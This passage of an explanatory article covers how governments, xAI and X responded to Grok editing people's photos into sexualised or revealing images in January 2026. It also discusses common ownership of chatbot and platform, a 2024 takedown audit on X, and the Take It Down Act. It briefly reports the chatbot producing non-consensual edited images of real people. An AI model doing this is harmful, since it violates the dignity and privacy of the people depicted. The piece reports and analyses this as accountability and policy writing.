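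Some governments acted against Grok within days. Indonesia blocked it on 10 January 2026, Malaysia blocked it the next day, and the Philippines followed. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks later that month after the company promised safeguards, and Indonesia conditionally lifted its block on 1 February.

The blocks probably put pressure on xAI, but many countries were pressing X at the same time, so it is hard to say which of them brought about the mid-January restrictions. Blocking is also a clumsy way to stop a chatbot that posts on social media. A country can block Grok's own website fairly easily, but the @grok account is part of X, so to block its replies a government needs X's cooperation or has to block the whole platform.

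### When one company owns the chatbot and the platform

Twitter could have suspended Tay if Microsoft had refused to take it offline. No outside platform can suspend Grok on X, because SpaceX owns both. A victim who reports one of Grok's posts is asking SpaceX to rule against its own product when that product may be bringing in users. SpaceX also decides which posts to delete, what researchers can see, and whether Grok appears in the risk reports.

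Common ownership can also speed up a response, because xAI's engineers can fix the chatbot while X's staff remove its posts, and neither has to wait for another company. In January 2026 the group controlled everything it needed to switch off image editing across X at once, but it chose not to, and announced a block only eleven days after its first official response.

An experiment on X from before the flood of images suggests that the company might act faster if it had a financial reason to. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 audit in which Qiwei and others reported non-consensual sexual content on X. X removed nothing within three weeks when the reports cited lack of consent, but it removed content quickly when they claimed copyright. American copyright law protects platforms from damages if they remove material promptly after a valid complaint, which gave X a financial reason to act on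 the copyright reports.

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, uses a similar approach. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove intimate images, including realistic fakes, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The duty applies whether a user or the platform's own chatbot made the image. But it covers only nudity and sexual acts, so a woman whose photo Grok has edited to show her in a bikini would probably have to rely on X's rules, or on the copyright in the photo if she took it herself.
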